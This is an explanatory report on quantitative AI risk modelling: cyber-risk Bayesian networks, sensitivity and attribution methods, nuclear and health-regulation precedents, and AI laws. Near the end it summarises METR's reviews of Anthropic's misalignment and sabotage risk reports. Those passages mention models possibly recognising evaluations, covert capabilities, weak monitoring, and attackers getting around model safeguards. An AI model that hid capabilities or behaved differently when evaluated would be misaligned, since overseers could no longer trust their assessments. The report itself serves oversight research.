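Each model covers one combination of attacker, target and method. The weakest attackers are hobbyists sending phishing emails, and the strongest are elite state agencies stealing secrets. The other seven models cover data breaches, the sale of stolen logins, denial-of-service attacks, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure. All nine use the same equation:

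expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself a product of the probabilities for its steps. The team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, to divide each attack into steps such as getting into a network, gaining higher privileges and moving to other machines. An attacker who fails at any step fails the whole attack, so each step needs only one probability, the chance that it succeeds if the previous step did. With only these probabilities, the Bayesian network can't be used to answer most other questions, such as how likely one step is to work given that another has.

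The network represents AI capability with two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. The value entered in the network is the hardest task an AI system can complete, and most of the factors depend on one of the two benchmarks. Anyone can therefore enter a new score without consulting the experts again.

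The team ran each model with no AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with a hypothetical AI that solves every task. The October 2025 setting assumes that AI completes 55% of Cybench, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and 12.5% of BountyBench, as an OpenAI coding agent did. GPT-4o had solved only 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024. AI has improved a great deal since October 2025, so results labelled "state of the art" now describe old systems. The hypothetical setting may be closer to the present, but it is the top of the scale, so the network can't represent any progress beyond solving every task in both benchmarks.

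### Sensitivity when everything multiplies

Because the factors are all multiplied together, raising any one of them by 10% raises the expected damage by 10%. Every factor therefore has an elasticity of exactly 1, and a tornado chart that varied them all by the same percentage would show identical bars. Their effects on the estimate differ only because some factors could plausibly move further than others.

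The current probability that a step in an attack succeeds limits how much raising that probability could increase the damage. Making the step certain to succeed would increase the damage by only a quarter if it already works 80% of the time, but could increase it tenfold if it works 10% of the time. SaferAI's forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* ranks steps by the negative logarithm of each step's probability, as a share of the total for all steps. In the model of ransomware against small companies, gaining higher privileges is a bigger bottleneck than moving between machines for attackers without AI. For attackers with the AI of late 2025, moving between machines is the bigger bottleneck.

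Crossing values are just as easy to calculate. Suppose a model gives expected damage of $400 million a year and a regulator's threshold is $1 billion. Any one factor would have to be 2.5 times as large for the estimate to reach the threshold, so changing only a step whose probability is already above 0.4 would not be enough. SaferAI's results don't include crossing values, but a reader with a model's factor estimates could quickly calculate them.

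To save the experts' time, the team didn't ask how AI would affect steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. By the same arithmetic, leaving out one such step can hide an increase of at most 18%, and leaving out three can hide up to 63%.

### Where the estimates came from

Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine models, the one for ransomware against small companies. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each of ten factors at five levels of AI capability, they had to give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop led by superforecasters and revised them.

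This was too slow and expensive to repeat eight times, so the team used simulated experts for the other models. They prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

To combine the estimates, the team fitted a distribution to each answer and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. Each draw takes all its factors from one randomly chosen expert. This matters because someone who expects AI to attract many more attackers may also expect it to make each attack more damaging. Suppose one expert thinks AI triples all four factors and another thinks it changes none of them. If each draw uses one expert, the combined multiplier is 81 half the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 41. Choosing an expert separately for each factor would give an average of 16.

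### What the Shapley attribution explains

SaferAI used Shapley values to divide the effect of AI among the four factors. These values divide the change in estimated damage between a world without AI and a world with it, not the variance of the estimate.

The calculation switches factors from their average without AI to their average with AI, one at a time, and records how much the logarithm of total risk changes. It then averages over every order of switching. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the order makes no difference and each factor's Shapley value is simply

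log (factor with AI / factor without AI)

The team divides each value by the sum of their sizes to get percentages. In this invented example, AI triples the total risk.

| Factor | Multiplied by | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 2 | 0.69 | 45% |
| Attempts per attacker | 0.8 | −0.22 | −14% |
| Chance of success | 1.5 | 0.41 | 26% |
| Damage per success | 1.25 | 0.22 | 14% |

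This shortcut works only for a pure product. In the network with four variables, raising P(C) from 0.2 to 0.5 multiplies the headline estimate by 2.5 if that change is made first, but by 3.0 if the chance of harm when safeguards fail on a dangerous model has already risen from 0.10 to 0.30. Because the multiplier depends on the order, the effect is averaged over both orders, which gives P(C) 54% of the combined increase on a log scale.

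No single factor had the largest influence in all nine of SaferAI's models. A factor that explained most of the change in one model could be unimportant in another, or reduce the risk. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest influence. SaferAI also analysed the steps of an attack and found that five, including initial access and privilege escalation, had more influence than the rest, but again saw no consistent pattern.

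These percentages don't show the size of the change. If every logarithm in the table were a tenth as large, the shares would be the same, but total risk would rise by only 12%. The percentages also leave out uncertainty, so the ranking doesn't show which number to research next. A factor whose increase is known exactly can have the largest share, while a factor that might halve or double has a share of zero if its average stays the same.

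Using the averages of the factors can also understate the increase in total risk. In the example of the two experts, each of the four factors doubles on average, which implies a 16-fold increase. But the average increase in total risk was 41-fold, because the high estimates came from the same expert. An attribution based on the averages would divide only the 16-fold increase among the factors.

### What the delta results explain

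To analyze uncertainty, the team calculated Borgonovo's delta for each of the four factors in each model, at each level of AI capability. Delta measures how far the distribution of total risk shifts once one factor is known. No single factor was enough to explain the spread, and the team concluded that all four contribute similarly.

This sensitivity result suggests that a single study is unlikely to settle the matter. But the factors are very broad. "Chance of success" combines as many as 14 steps, and the analysis doesn't show which of them is responsible for its share. It also doesn't test an arc or a missing variable. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests that risk models can show where new evaluations would have the greatest impact, but that would take a finer analysis than this one.

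The sampling method may also make the factors seem more similar in importance than they are. If each draw takes all its values from one expert, knowing one factor's value helps identify the expert, and therefore helps predict the other factors. With the two experts above, delta is 0.5 for every factor, and it would still be 0.5 if they disagreed tenfold about the number of attackers and by only 10% about the damage. Real experts give overlapping ranges, which weakens this effect, but calculating delta separately for each expert would show how much of the similarity it explains.

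Sensitivity analysis can't compute a delta for a variable that isn't in the model. SaferAI assumed that attackers have full use of the AI's abilities, because people can still get around the safeguards on leading models. The team suggests adding a variable for the probability that an attacker gets this access. If that probability could be anywhere from 10% to 100%, the AI's contribution to risk could vary about tenfold, and neither published ranking would show this.

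### Human and simulated experts disagree by more than tenfold

Only the ransomware model for small companies has estimates from both human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

Multiplication compounds these errors. If two quantities are each 70% too low, their product is about one-eleventh of what it should be. In SaferAI's results, the increase in total risk estimated by human experts was sometimes more than ten times that estimated by simulated experts. The human experts also gave extreme outcomes a higher probability, and their average was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated draws.

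The choice of estimator may therefore matter more than any of the four factors, yet neither the Shapley attribution nor the delta analysis includes it. The team accepts that its totals from simulated experts may be systematically too low, which would affect eight of the nine models. One remedy would be to add the type of estimator to the network as a two-state variable and compare its influence with that of the other inputs.

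With the AI of October 2025, risk rose in seven models but fell in two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The use of simulated experts probably also explains these surprising decreases. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would hinder highly skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than those in the model without AI, and this alone can lower an average. Suppose that damage without AI has a best guess of $1 million and a range from $0.5 million to $19.5 million. SaferAI's formula gives the best guess four times the weight of each end of the range, so the average damage is $4 million. If the best guess with AI doubles to $2 million but the range narrows to between $1 million and $3 million, the average falls to $2 million.

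The human estimates also had problems. One expert estimated a factor's value with AI at a third of its value without AI, apparently because they ignored the starting figure. Another gave the same answer at every capability level. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as they arguably should, and found correlations from 0.08 to 0.8 depending on the expert. Nine people are too few to average out such differences, and nobody knows which group is closer to the truth.

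### A proposal without results

In a January 2026 proposal from Berkeley, Jackson and colleagues recommend varying the probabilities of a network's root nodes, which have no parents, to see which changes most affect a risk threshold. They want to use the results to set "sub-thresholds", limits on individual variables that would warn people before the overall risk became intolerable.

The paper that models phishing reports no sensitivity analysis or value-of-information result. Its network illustrates how variables such as an AI's mastery of language and a company's email filters might affect whether an employee opens a malicious email. The evidence gathered for it includes an experiment in which automated phishing emails persuaded 54% of recipients to click, as many as emails by human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. But the paper acknowledges that there is still no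 standard method for turning such findings into the probabilities a network needs. The Australian fish network that it cites as a precedent came with sensitivity analyses of both its findings and its parameters.

A sub-threshold is a crossing value. In the network with four variables, C is the only root node, and the headline estimate reaches 1% when P(C) reaches 0.448. A regulator could adopt 0.448 as a limit, but it would be safe only if the other eight parameters were right. If the chance of harm when safeguards fail on a dangerous model were 0.18 instead of 0.10, the limit would have to be about 0.3. Analysts who varied only the root nodes would miss this and would also leave the evaluation's detection rate untested. The proposal would work better if analysts varied every table and set sub-thresholds for combinations of variables.

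### Independence, several models and stable rankings

In the September 2026 workshop report, Jackson and colleagues explain why most AI risk models still treat their parameters as independent. The number of possible pairwise correlations grows with the square of the number of parameters, from 10 for five parameters to 45 for ten. Nobody has the data to estimate so many correlations, and adding them can introduce more uncertainty than it removes.

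They also think the independence assumption is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping that malware avoid detection. SaferAI's design captures some of this correlation, because a higher benchmark score raises the estimates for many steps together and each draw uses one expert's views. It doesn't capture doubts that affect several of one expert's answers, such as whether benchmark scores predict much about real attacks. The resulting error can be substantial. In the earlier two-parameter example, correlation made the worst combination five times as likely.

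Workshop participants broadly agreed that the field needs several models instead of one. A model for deciding whether risk has crossed a threshold may have to be simple near that threshold, while a model for choosing between safeguards needs more detail about how each one works. Comparing models with different assumptions is also a way to test them. Two models might give very different estimates of the expected damage and still show that the same safeguard reduces it most. That result is enough for someone choosing a safeguard but not for a regulator with a threshold, especially since a model that covers only some scenarios may give a lower bound on the total risk.

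The report also proposes a quality check for models that nobody can test against real disasters. If the Shapley ranking of the variables stays the same when different people supply the estimates, the model is at least internally coherent. SaferAI's ransomware model is well suited to this check because it has two sets of experts, but its main results compare the two sets' totals and ranges, not their rankings.

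Passing the check would be weak evidence about the headline estimate. Suppose the humans expect AI to increase risk a hundredfold, and the simulated experts give half the humans' log increase for every factor. The simulated experts' total increase would be tenfold, but the Shapley shares would be identical. A stable ranking supports decisions about which factor to tackle first, but deciding whether risk exceeds a threshold also requires a stable total.

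Outsiders may not be able to run such checks. Some workshop participants favoured giving full details only to trusted technical bodies, since a precise account of an attack could help attackers. They suggested that a model's structure is often more useful and less risky to share than its parameter values. With only the structure, a reader can look for missing arcs but can't calculate a tornado chart. Someone with access to the parameter values would have to calculate the chart and publish it.

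### Would it be better to ask for the answer directly?

A critic on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, raised a more basic objection to SaferAI's post. The critic guessed that experts would give better estimates if they heard a detailed description of an AI system and were asked how much damage it would do. In this view, a model's accuracy depends mostly on whether it includes every consideration that could greatly change the answer, and multiplying carefully judged steps helps little if the model omits such a consideration.

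The critic had in mind several responses that SaferAI's models omit. If AI makes attacks more profitable, the number of attacks might rise sharply, and companies that are losing money might then spend much more on defence. AI could also help defenders find and fix their own vulnerabilities, and governments might step in if the damage became severe. In Bayesian network terms, these omissions are missing variables and arcs, and some form feedback loops, which a standard network can't represent.

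Krys, who co-wrote the SaferAI report, agreed that profits and defences could have such effects but doubted that direct questions would handle them better. Experts would have to model everything in their heads, and they often interpret even narrow questions differently. If they gave different totals, nobody would know whether they disagreed about the facts or had imagined different attacks. Krys also cited older research in which breaking a question into parts improved people's estimates, but conceded that errors in recombining the parts might cancel the benefit.

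His main defence was that estimating the total risk is only half the purpose. SaferAI also wants to know where the risk comes from, so that defenders and evaluators can decide what to work on, and a single number from an expert can't show that.

The critic replied that experts who agree on every narrow question but not on the total must disagree about the model. Using only their narrow answers hides this disagreement, because the organisers chose the model's structure. The problem is especially serious for sensitivity analysis, because a Shapley or delta ranking includes only the factors in the model. Suppose that doubling the damage per attack also doubled the number of attackers. Risk would quadruple, and the ranking would attribute half the increase to "number of attackers", although the change in damage caused all of it.

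*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a survey that directly asked experts to estimate the damage from self-spreading computer worms in 2026, with and without the assumption that AI systems able to help create them were widely available. The assumption roughly tripled the experts' median probability of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion. It also raised their median expected damage from all worms two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

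This is an analysis of sensitivity to a finding, done without a Bayesian network, and it gives AI companies a reason to test for the capability. But the sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards and release policies would reduce the risk most. A model that separates the steps of an attack makes that easier to work out.

The critic is probably right that a model with fixed attackers and defenders shouldn't overrule experts who have thought about how both would react. But Krys is right that a total with no breakdown gives people little to check or act on. The two methods also work well together. Asking each expert for a direct estimate adds only one question to the 50 that SaferAI's experts already answered. If the direct estimates were five times the model's, that would strongly suggest the model was missing something, which analyzing its existing factors couldn't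 reveal. Krys said that SaferAI would like to use both methods and calibrate the detailed models against the direct answers, but it has lacked the time and the money to pay the experts.

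## What reviewers and regulators ask to see

Owners of American nuclear plants often use a risk model to argue for a change, such as leaving a backup diesel generator out of service for longer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has encouraged the use of these models since 1995. They usually estimate core damage frequency, which is roughly the yearly chance of an accident that damages the reactor core. The NRC asks more specific questions about this number than AI regulators have asked about anything so far.

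### Key assumptions in a nuclear risk model

Under the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, an increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million per year normally counts as very small. The NRC allows an increase of up to one in 100,000 per year only if the plant's total frequency is below about one in 10,000 per year. Regulatory Guide 1.200 covers the quality of the model, and EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, publishes a method for meeting that guide's requirements on modelling uncertainty. Both regulatory guides describe approaches that the NRC already accepts, but they are not law, and a plant owner can propose another approach.

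Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, explain how to handle doubts about the model in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They call an assumption "key" if it could influence a decision by changing the results behind it. An assumption can therefore be key to one decision and not to another. In the running example, no plausible value of the evaluation's detection rate brings the headline estimate above 0.84%. The detection rate is therefore not key on its own when the threshold is 1%, but it is when the threshold is 0.5%.

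The engineering standard behind Regulatory Guide 1.200 requires analysts to identify and document uncertain assumptions at every step of building the model. For each one, they record which part of the model it affects, what they assumed, how an alternative would change the model and whether the assumption is deliberately cautious. They can then drop those that don't affect the decision. For the diesel generator, that leaves only assumptions about accidents that begin with a loss of outside power. But if the increase in risk is large enough for the plant's total risk to matter, uncertain assumptions about every other kind of accident become relevant again.

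Analysts may also skip the search for alternatives when they have used a "consensus model", a method the field already accepts. If two supposed consensus models give different answers, neither qualifies. AI risk modellers can't use this exemption yet because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, their field has no agreed state of the art.

The advice on reactors that nobody has built yet fits AI better. Their designers have no operating data, so they have to make assumptions. Drouin and colleagues want designers to explain the basis for each assumption and check it when data arrive, and warn applicants to expect the regulator to require both. An AI developer could do the same with a claim such as "safeguards fail on half of dangerous models", by stating in advance what evidence after release would show it was wrong.

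### Three importance measures

Nuclear analysts also rank components by importance. Suppose R is the current risk, R₁ is the risk if a component has certainly failed and R₀ is the risk if it can't fail. The three usual measures are

Birnbaum importance = R₁ − R₀

Fussell–Vesely importance = (R − R₀) / R

risk achievement worth = R₁ / R

Birnbaum importance is the difference in risk between the component failing and working. If failures are independent, it is also the slope of the sensitivity function for the component's failure probability. Fussell–Vesely importance is the share of the risk that comes from combinations of failures that include this component's. Analysts commonly approximate it as the share of the risk that would disappear if the component never failed. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the risk would rise if the component failed.

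A very reliable component can have a high risk achievement worth and a low Fussell–Vesely importance, because its failure would greatly increase risk but is rare, so analysts use the two measures together. NEI 00-04, an industry guideline that the NRC has endorsed, marks a component as a candidate for stricter treatment if its Fussell–Vesely importance is above 0.005 or its risk achievement worth is above 2. Those cut-offs suit models with thousands of possible failures, but nearly every variable in a four-variable network would exceed them.

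### Observing a failure or forcing one

The measures come from fault trees, which show how combinations of basic events, such as a pump failing to start, can lead to an accident. Analysts usually treat basic events as independent, so R₁ has only one meaning, but it can have two in a Bayesian network.

Suppose an inspector looks at the safeguards of the unflagged AI model and finds that they have failed. Safeguards fail more often on dangerous models, so the probability that this model has the capability rises from 5.3% to 21.7%:

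P(H | safeguards observed to fail) = 0.2174 × 0.10 + 0.7826 × 0.01 = 0.0296, or 2.96%

Now suppose instead that an engineer switches the safeguards off. This is no evidence about the capability, so its probability stays at 5.3%:

P(H | safeguards forced to fail) = 0.0526 × 0.10 + 0.9474 × 0.01 = 0.0147, or 1.47%

Observing the safeguards fail multiplies the headline estimate by 6.3, and forcing them to fail multiplies it by 3.1. A report could give either number as the safeguards' risk achievement worth.

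| Measure | Capability | Safeguards, observed | Safeguards, forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance (percentage points) | 5.31 | 2.83 | 1.33 |
| Fussell–Vesely importance | 60% | 73% | 69% |
| Risk achievement worth | 11.7 | 6.3 | 3.1 |

The capability, C, needs only one column because it has no parents, so observing it and forcing it give the same answer, as they do for independent basic events in a fault tree. If S also had no parents, with a failure rate of 0.18 for every model, its risk achievement worth would be 3.8 whether its failure was observed or forced.

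The two calculations can differ much more than they do here. If the evaluation is run and flags the model, the estimate made beforehand is multiplied by 3.0. If somebody wrote "flagged" in the file without running the evaluation, the risk would stay the same.

In most Bayesian network software, setting a variable to a state enters a finding by default, which means the state is treated as observed. To model an intervention that forces the state, the analyst first deletes the arcs into the variable and then sets it. Jackson and colleagues credit Judea Pearl's do-calculus with providing a way to predict the effects of deliberate interventions. The result is correct only if the remaining arcs represent causes, and they may not in a network built to fit correlations.

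A report has to state whether it used the observed or the forced version. An analyst should use the observed version to interpret an inspection and the forced version to decide whether to remove or strengthen a safeguard. A developer would exaggerate the effect of switching off its safeguards by quoting 6.3, because about 60% of the increase comes from what an observed failure reveals about the model. It would understate the danger by quoting 3.1 after an inspector had found a real failure.

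Nuclear analysts face the same problem when components share a cause of failure. If one of two identical pumps breaks down, the other may have the same defect, but if the first is only out for planned maintenance, the other is no more likely to fail than before.

Importance measures also depend on how conservative the rest of the model is. Drouin and colleagues warn that a conservative assumption in one part of a model can hide the significance of another part, especially in a ranking. Suppose the modeller cautiously sets the chance of harm at 0.003 instead of 0.001 when the capability is absent and the safeguards hold. The headline estimate rises to 0.64%. The forced Fussell–Vesely importance of the safeguards falls from 69% to 47%, and that of the capability from 60% to 42%, although neither has changed. A deliberately high estimate can therefore be a bad basis for choosing what to fix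 first, even if it is suitable for a yes-or-no decision.

### Health economists have to hand over the model

Value of information influences official decisions more in health care than in most fields. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides whether the National Health Service should pay for new treatments. Besides accepting or rejecting a treatment, its committees can recommend it only for use in research, or fund it temporarily while researchers collect more evidence. An estimate of the value of further evidence is directly relevant to choosing among these options.

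NICE doesn't require companies to provide a value of information analysis, even though the method is well established and NICE has a use for it. Its standard methods do require a probabilistic sensitivity analysis, in which all the uncertain inputs vary together, and someone else could calculate the value of information from that. Committees also expect to see how the results change under different structural assumptions.

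Companies also have to give NICE a working copy of their economic model, which an independent academic group examines and reruns with its own assumptions.

In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that NICE had acted unfairly by giving the drug company Eisai only a read-only version of an economic model. The model was behind guidance that restricted the use of donepezil, an Alzheimer's drug that Eisai sold, and Eisai disputed that guidance. Despite NICE's concerns about confidentiality and delay, the court sided with Eisai because the company couldn't test the model properly without changing its inputs. Eisai's commercial interest in finding faults was arguably a good reason to let it run those tests.

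### What AI rules require

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to both modelling and estimating systemic risks. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the Code to show compliance with the binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Measure 3.3 of the Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues note that the Code never defines that term. A company may express its risk estimates as probability distributions, but qualitative scores such as "moderate" are also allowed.

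The Code doesn't explicitly require a sensitivity analysis. The closest requirement is that companies, in their report on each AI model, justify accepting the risk and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A crossing value states such a condition precisely, whereas "if capabilities increase substantially" would give a reviewer very little information. In the running example, a developer could write that the justification fails if more than 44.8% of comparable models have the capability, or if the evaluation detects fewer than 35.2% of those that do.

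California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summaries of their risk assessments. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, but it does not set a maximum acceptable probability. Jackson and colleagues observe that it largely leaves the method of assessment undefined. It does not require sensitivity results, or even a quantitative model.

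New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes Illinois's law as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

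An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own framework without testing the risk estimate or asking how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the decision. If the framework required crossing values and a model that can be rerun, the auditor could check those too, so what an audit covers depends largely on what the company puts in its framework.

Touzet and colleagues suggest a stricter arrangement, closer to nuclear practice. Regulators would require developers to model their risks with scenarios that account for dependencies, and independent experts would audit the models. Regulators would then compare the results with thresholds set in advance before certifying a system for deployment. This would make sensitivity analysis much more important, because a developer whose estimate was just under the threshold would have an incentive to adjust a few doubtful inputs.

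### The premise behind a conclusion

Outside reviewers of AI companies have started to ask which assumptions matter most, even without a Bayesian network. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its conclusion about misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend) on eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop several kinds of harm.

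METR staff reviewed Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. But their main reason was that the AI models had limited capabilities, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

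This is a sensitivity result in words. If the conclusion depends mainly on limited capabilities, it could be false for a more capable model with the same safeguards and training. In the running example, an unflagged model has a 0.469% chance of causing harm, mostly because it probably lacks the capability. For a successor that certainly had the capability, the same safeguards would leave a risk of 5.5%. A reader who knew only that a reviewer had agreed with the 0.469% would not expect this increase.

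The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, although it made no redactions. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version could therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

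Verbal probabilities also limit what a reviewer can calculate. Anthropic's sixth claim is that catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reviewer has to assign a number to "somewhat likely" before calculating a crossing value, and two careful readers might choose 55% and 75%. The report also lists limitations, including the possibility that AI models recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Such a list is much more useful when each item comes with an estimate of how much it would change the conclusion.

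In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on far more access. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the AI models of July 2026 were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The exact inputs matter most when two parties agree on the general level of a risk but disagree about whether it crosses a threshold.

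### What a reviewer needs to rerun the analysis

The checks a reviewer can make depend on what the developer hands over. In the running example:

| The reviewer has | What the reviewer can find out |
|---|---|
| The headline estimate and the current P(C) | No value of P(C) between 0.105 and 0.349 could bring the estimate to 1% |
| The diagram as well | Nobody drew an arc from the evaluation to the safeguards |
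| The formula for P(C) as well | The estimate reaches 1% at exactly 0.448 |
| A way to submit new values | P(C) = 0.3 and a harm probability of 0.18 are enough together |
| The whole file | Adding concealment could raise the estimate to 1.14% |

A complete file contains every variable and its states, every probability table, and the findings, which are entered separately from the tables. For an uncertainty analysis, the reviewer also needs the distributions, any correlations, and the code that combines the experts' answers, preferably with each expert's answers recorded separately. For value of information, the reviewer needs the options and the losses as well. The software version and random seed help explain small differences when the reviewer reruns the analysis.

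Even with all this, a reviewer could reproduce every number and still not know whether the inputs were sensible. To judge that, the reviewer needs a record of where each input came from. Workshop participants proposed a system to track the assumptions behind each parameter, the evidence for them, and the level of confidence. Jackson and colleagues add that modellers should update a model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, as well as on fixed dates.

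The reviewer should also be independent. Participants argued that an organisation shouldn't sell services to a developer and later audit it. Some wanted developers to build the baseline risk models and outsiders to challenge or extend them with their own information. Another idea is to assign evaluators at random, so that developers can't choose lenient ones.

### The confidentiality objection

Developers have serious reasons not to publish everything. Attack models could help attackers, as some workshop participants feared, and details of how a company trains its AI could help competitors. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described its aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

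METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, state that Anthropic had made redactions and describe which important evidence was missing. That is much better than saying nothing, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't check whether METR chose the right ones, so they have to trust its judgment as well as its honesty.

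In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR compared redacted and unredacted drafts and found the redactions justified on balance. In a later review of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) judged the redactions against four criteria and tried to mark where its own conclusions relied on evidence that the public couldn't see. Giving reviewers access doesn't guarantee their approval. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion.

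SB 53 has a similar rule. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe the redactions and give reasons for them as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Sensitivity results are sometimes safer to publish than the evidence behind them. A developer could state that its decision would change if the evaluation's detection rate were below 0.352 without revealing how the evaluation works. Public readers would then know the threshold, but they would still need the redacted evidence, or a trusted reviewer who had seen it, to judge whether the detection rate was below it.

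Publishing a whole sensitivity function can reveal conditional probabilities in the network. In the example, setting P(C) to 0 and then to 1 in the formula gives the chance of harm without the capability (0.19%) and with it (5.5%). In a large network, one curve would reveal much less about any single probability table.

Alternatively, the developer could keep the file and run it with values the reviewer chooses. Three runs would recover the curve for any one parameter, and the reviewer could test combinations the developer hadn't thought of. The developer would have to prove that it was running the same model it had used for its decision, perhaps by publishing a digital fingerprint of the file beforehand. This arrangement would work badly for questions about structure, such as whether a variable is missing.

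Somebody outside the company needs the whole file to answer those questions. Workshop participants suggested matching the level of detail to the recipient's security clearance and legal mandate, and legally protecting companies that reveal a danger before they have fixed it. Without that protection, a developer that finds an alarming crossing value has a good reason not to write it down.
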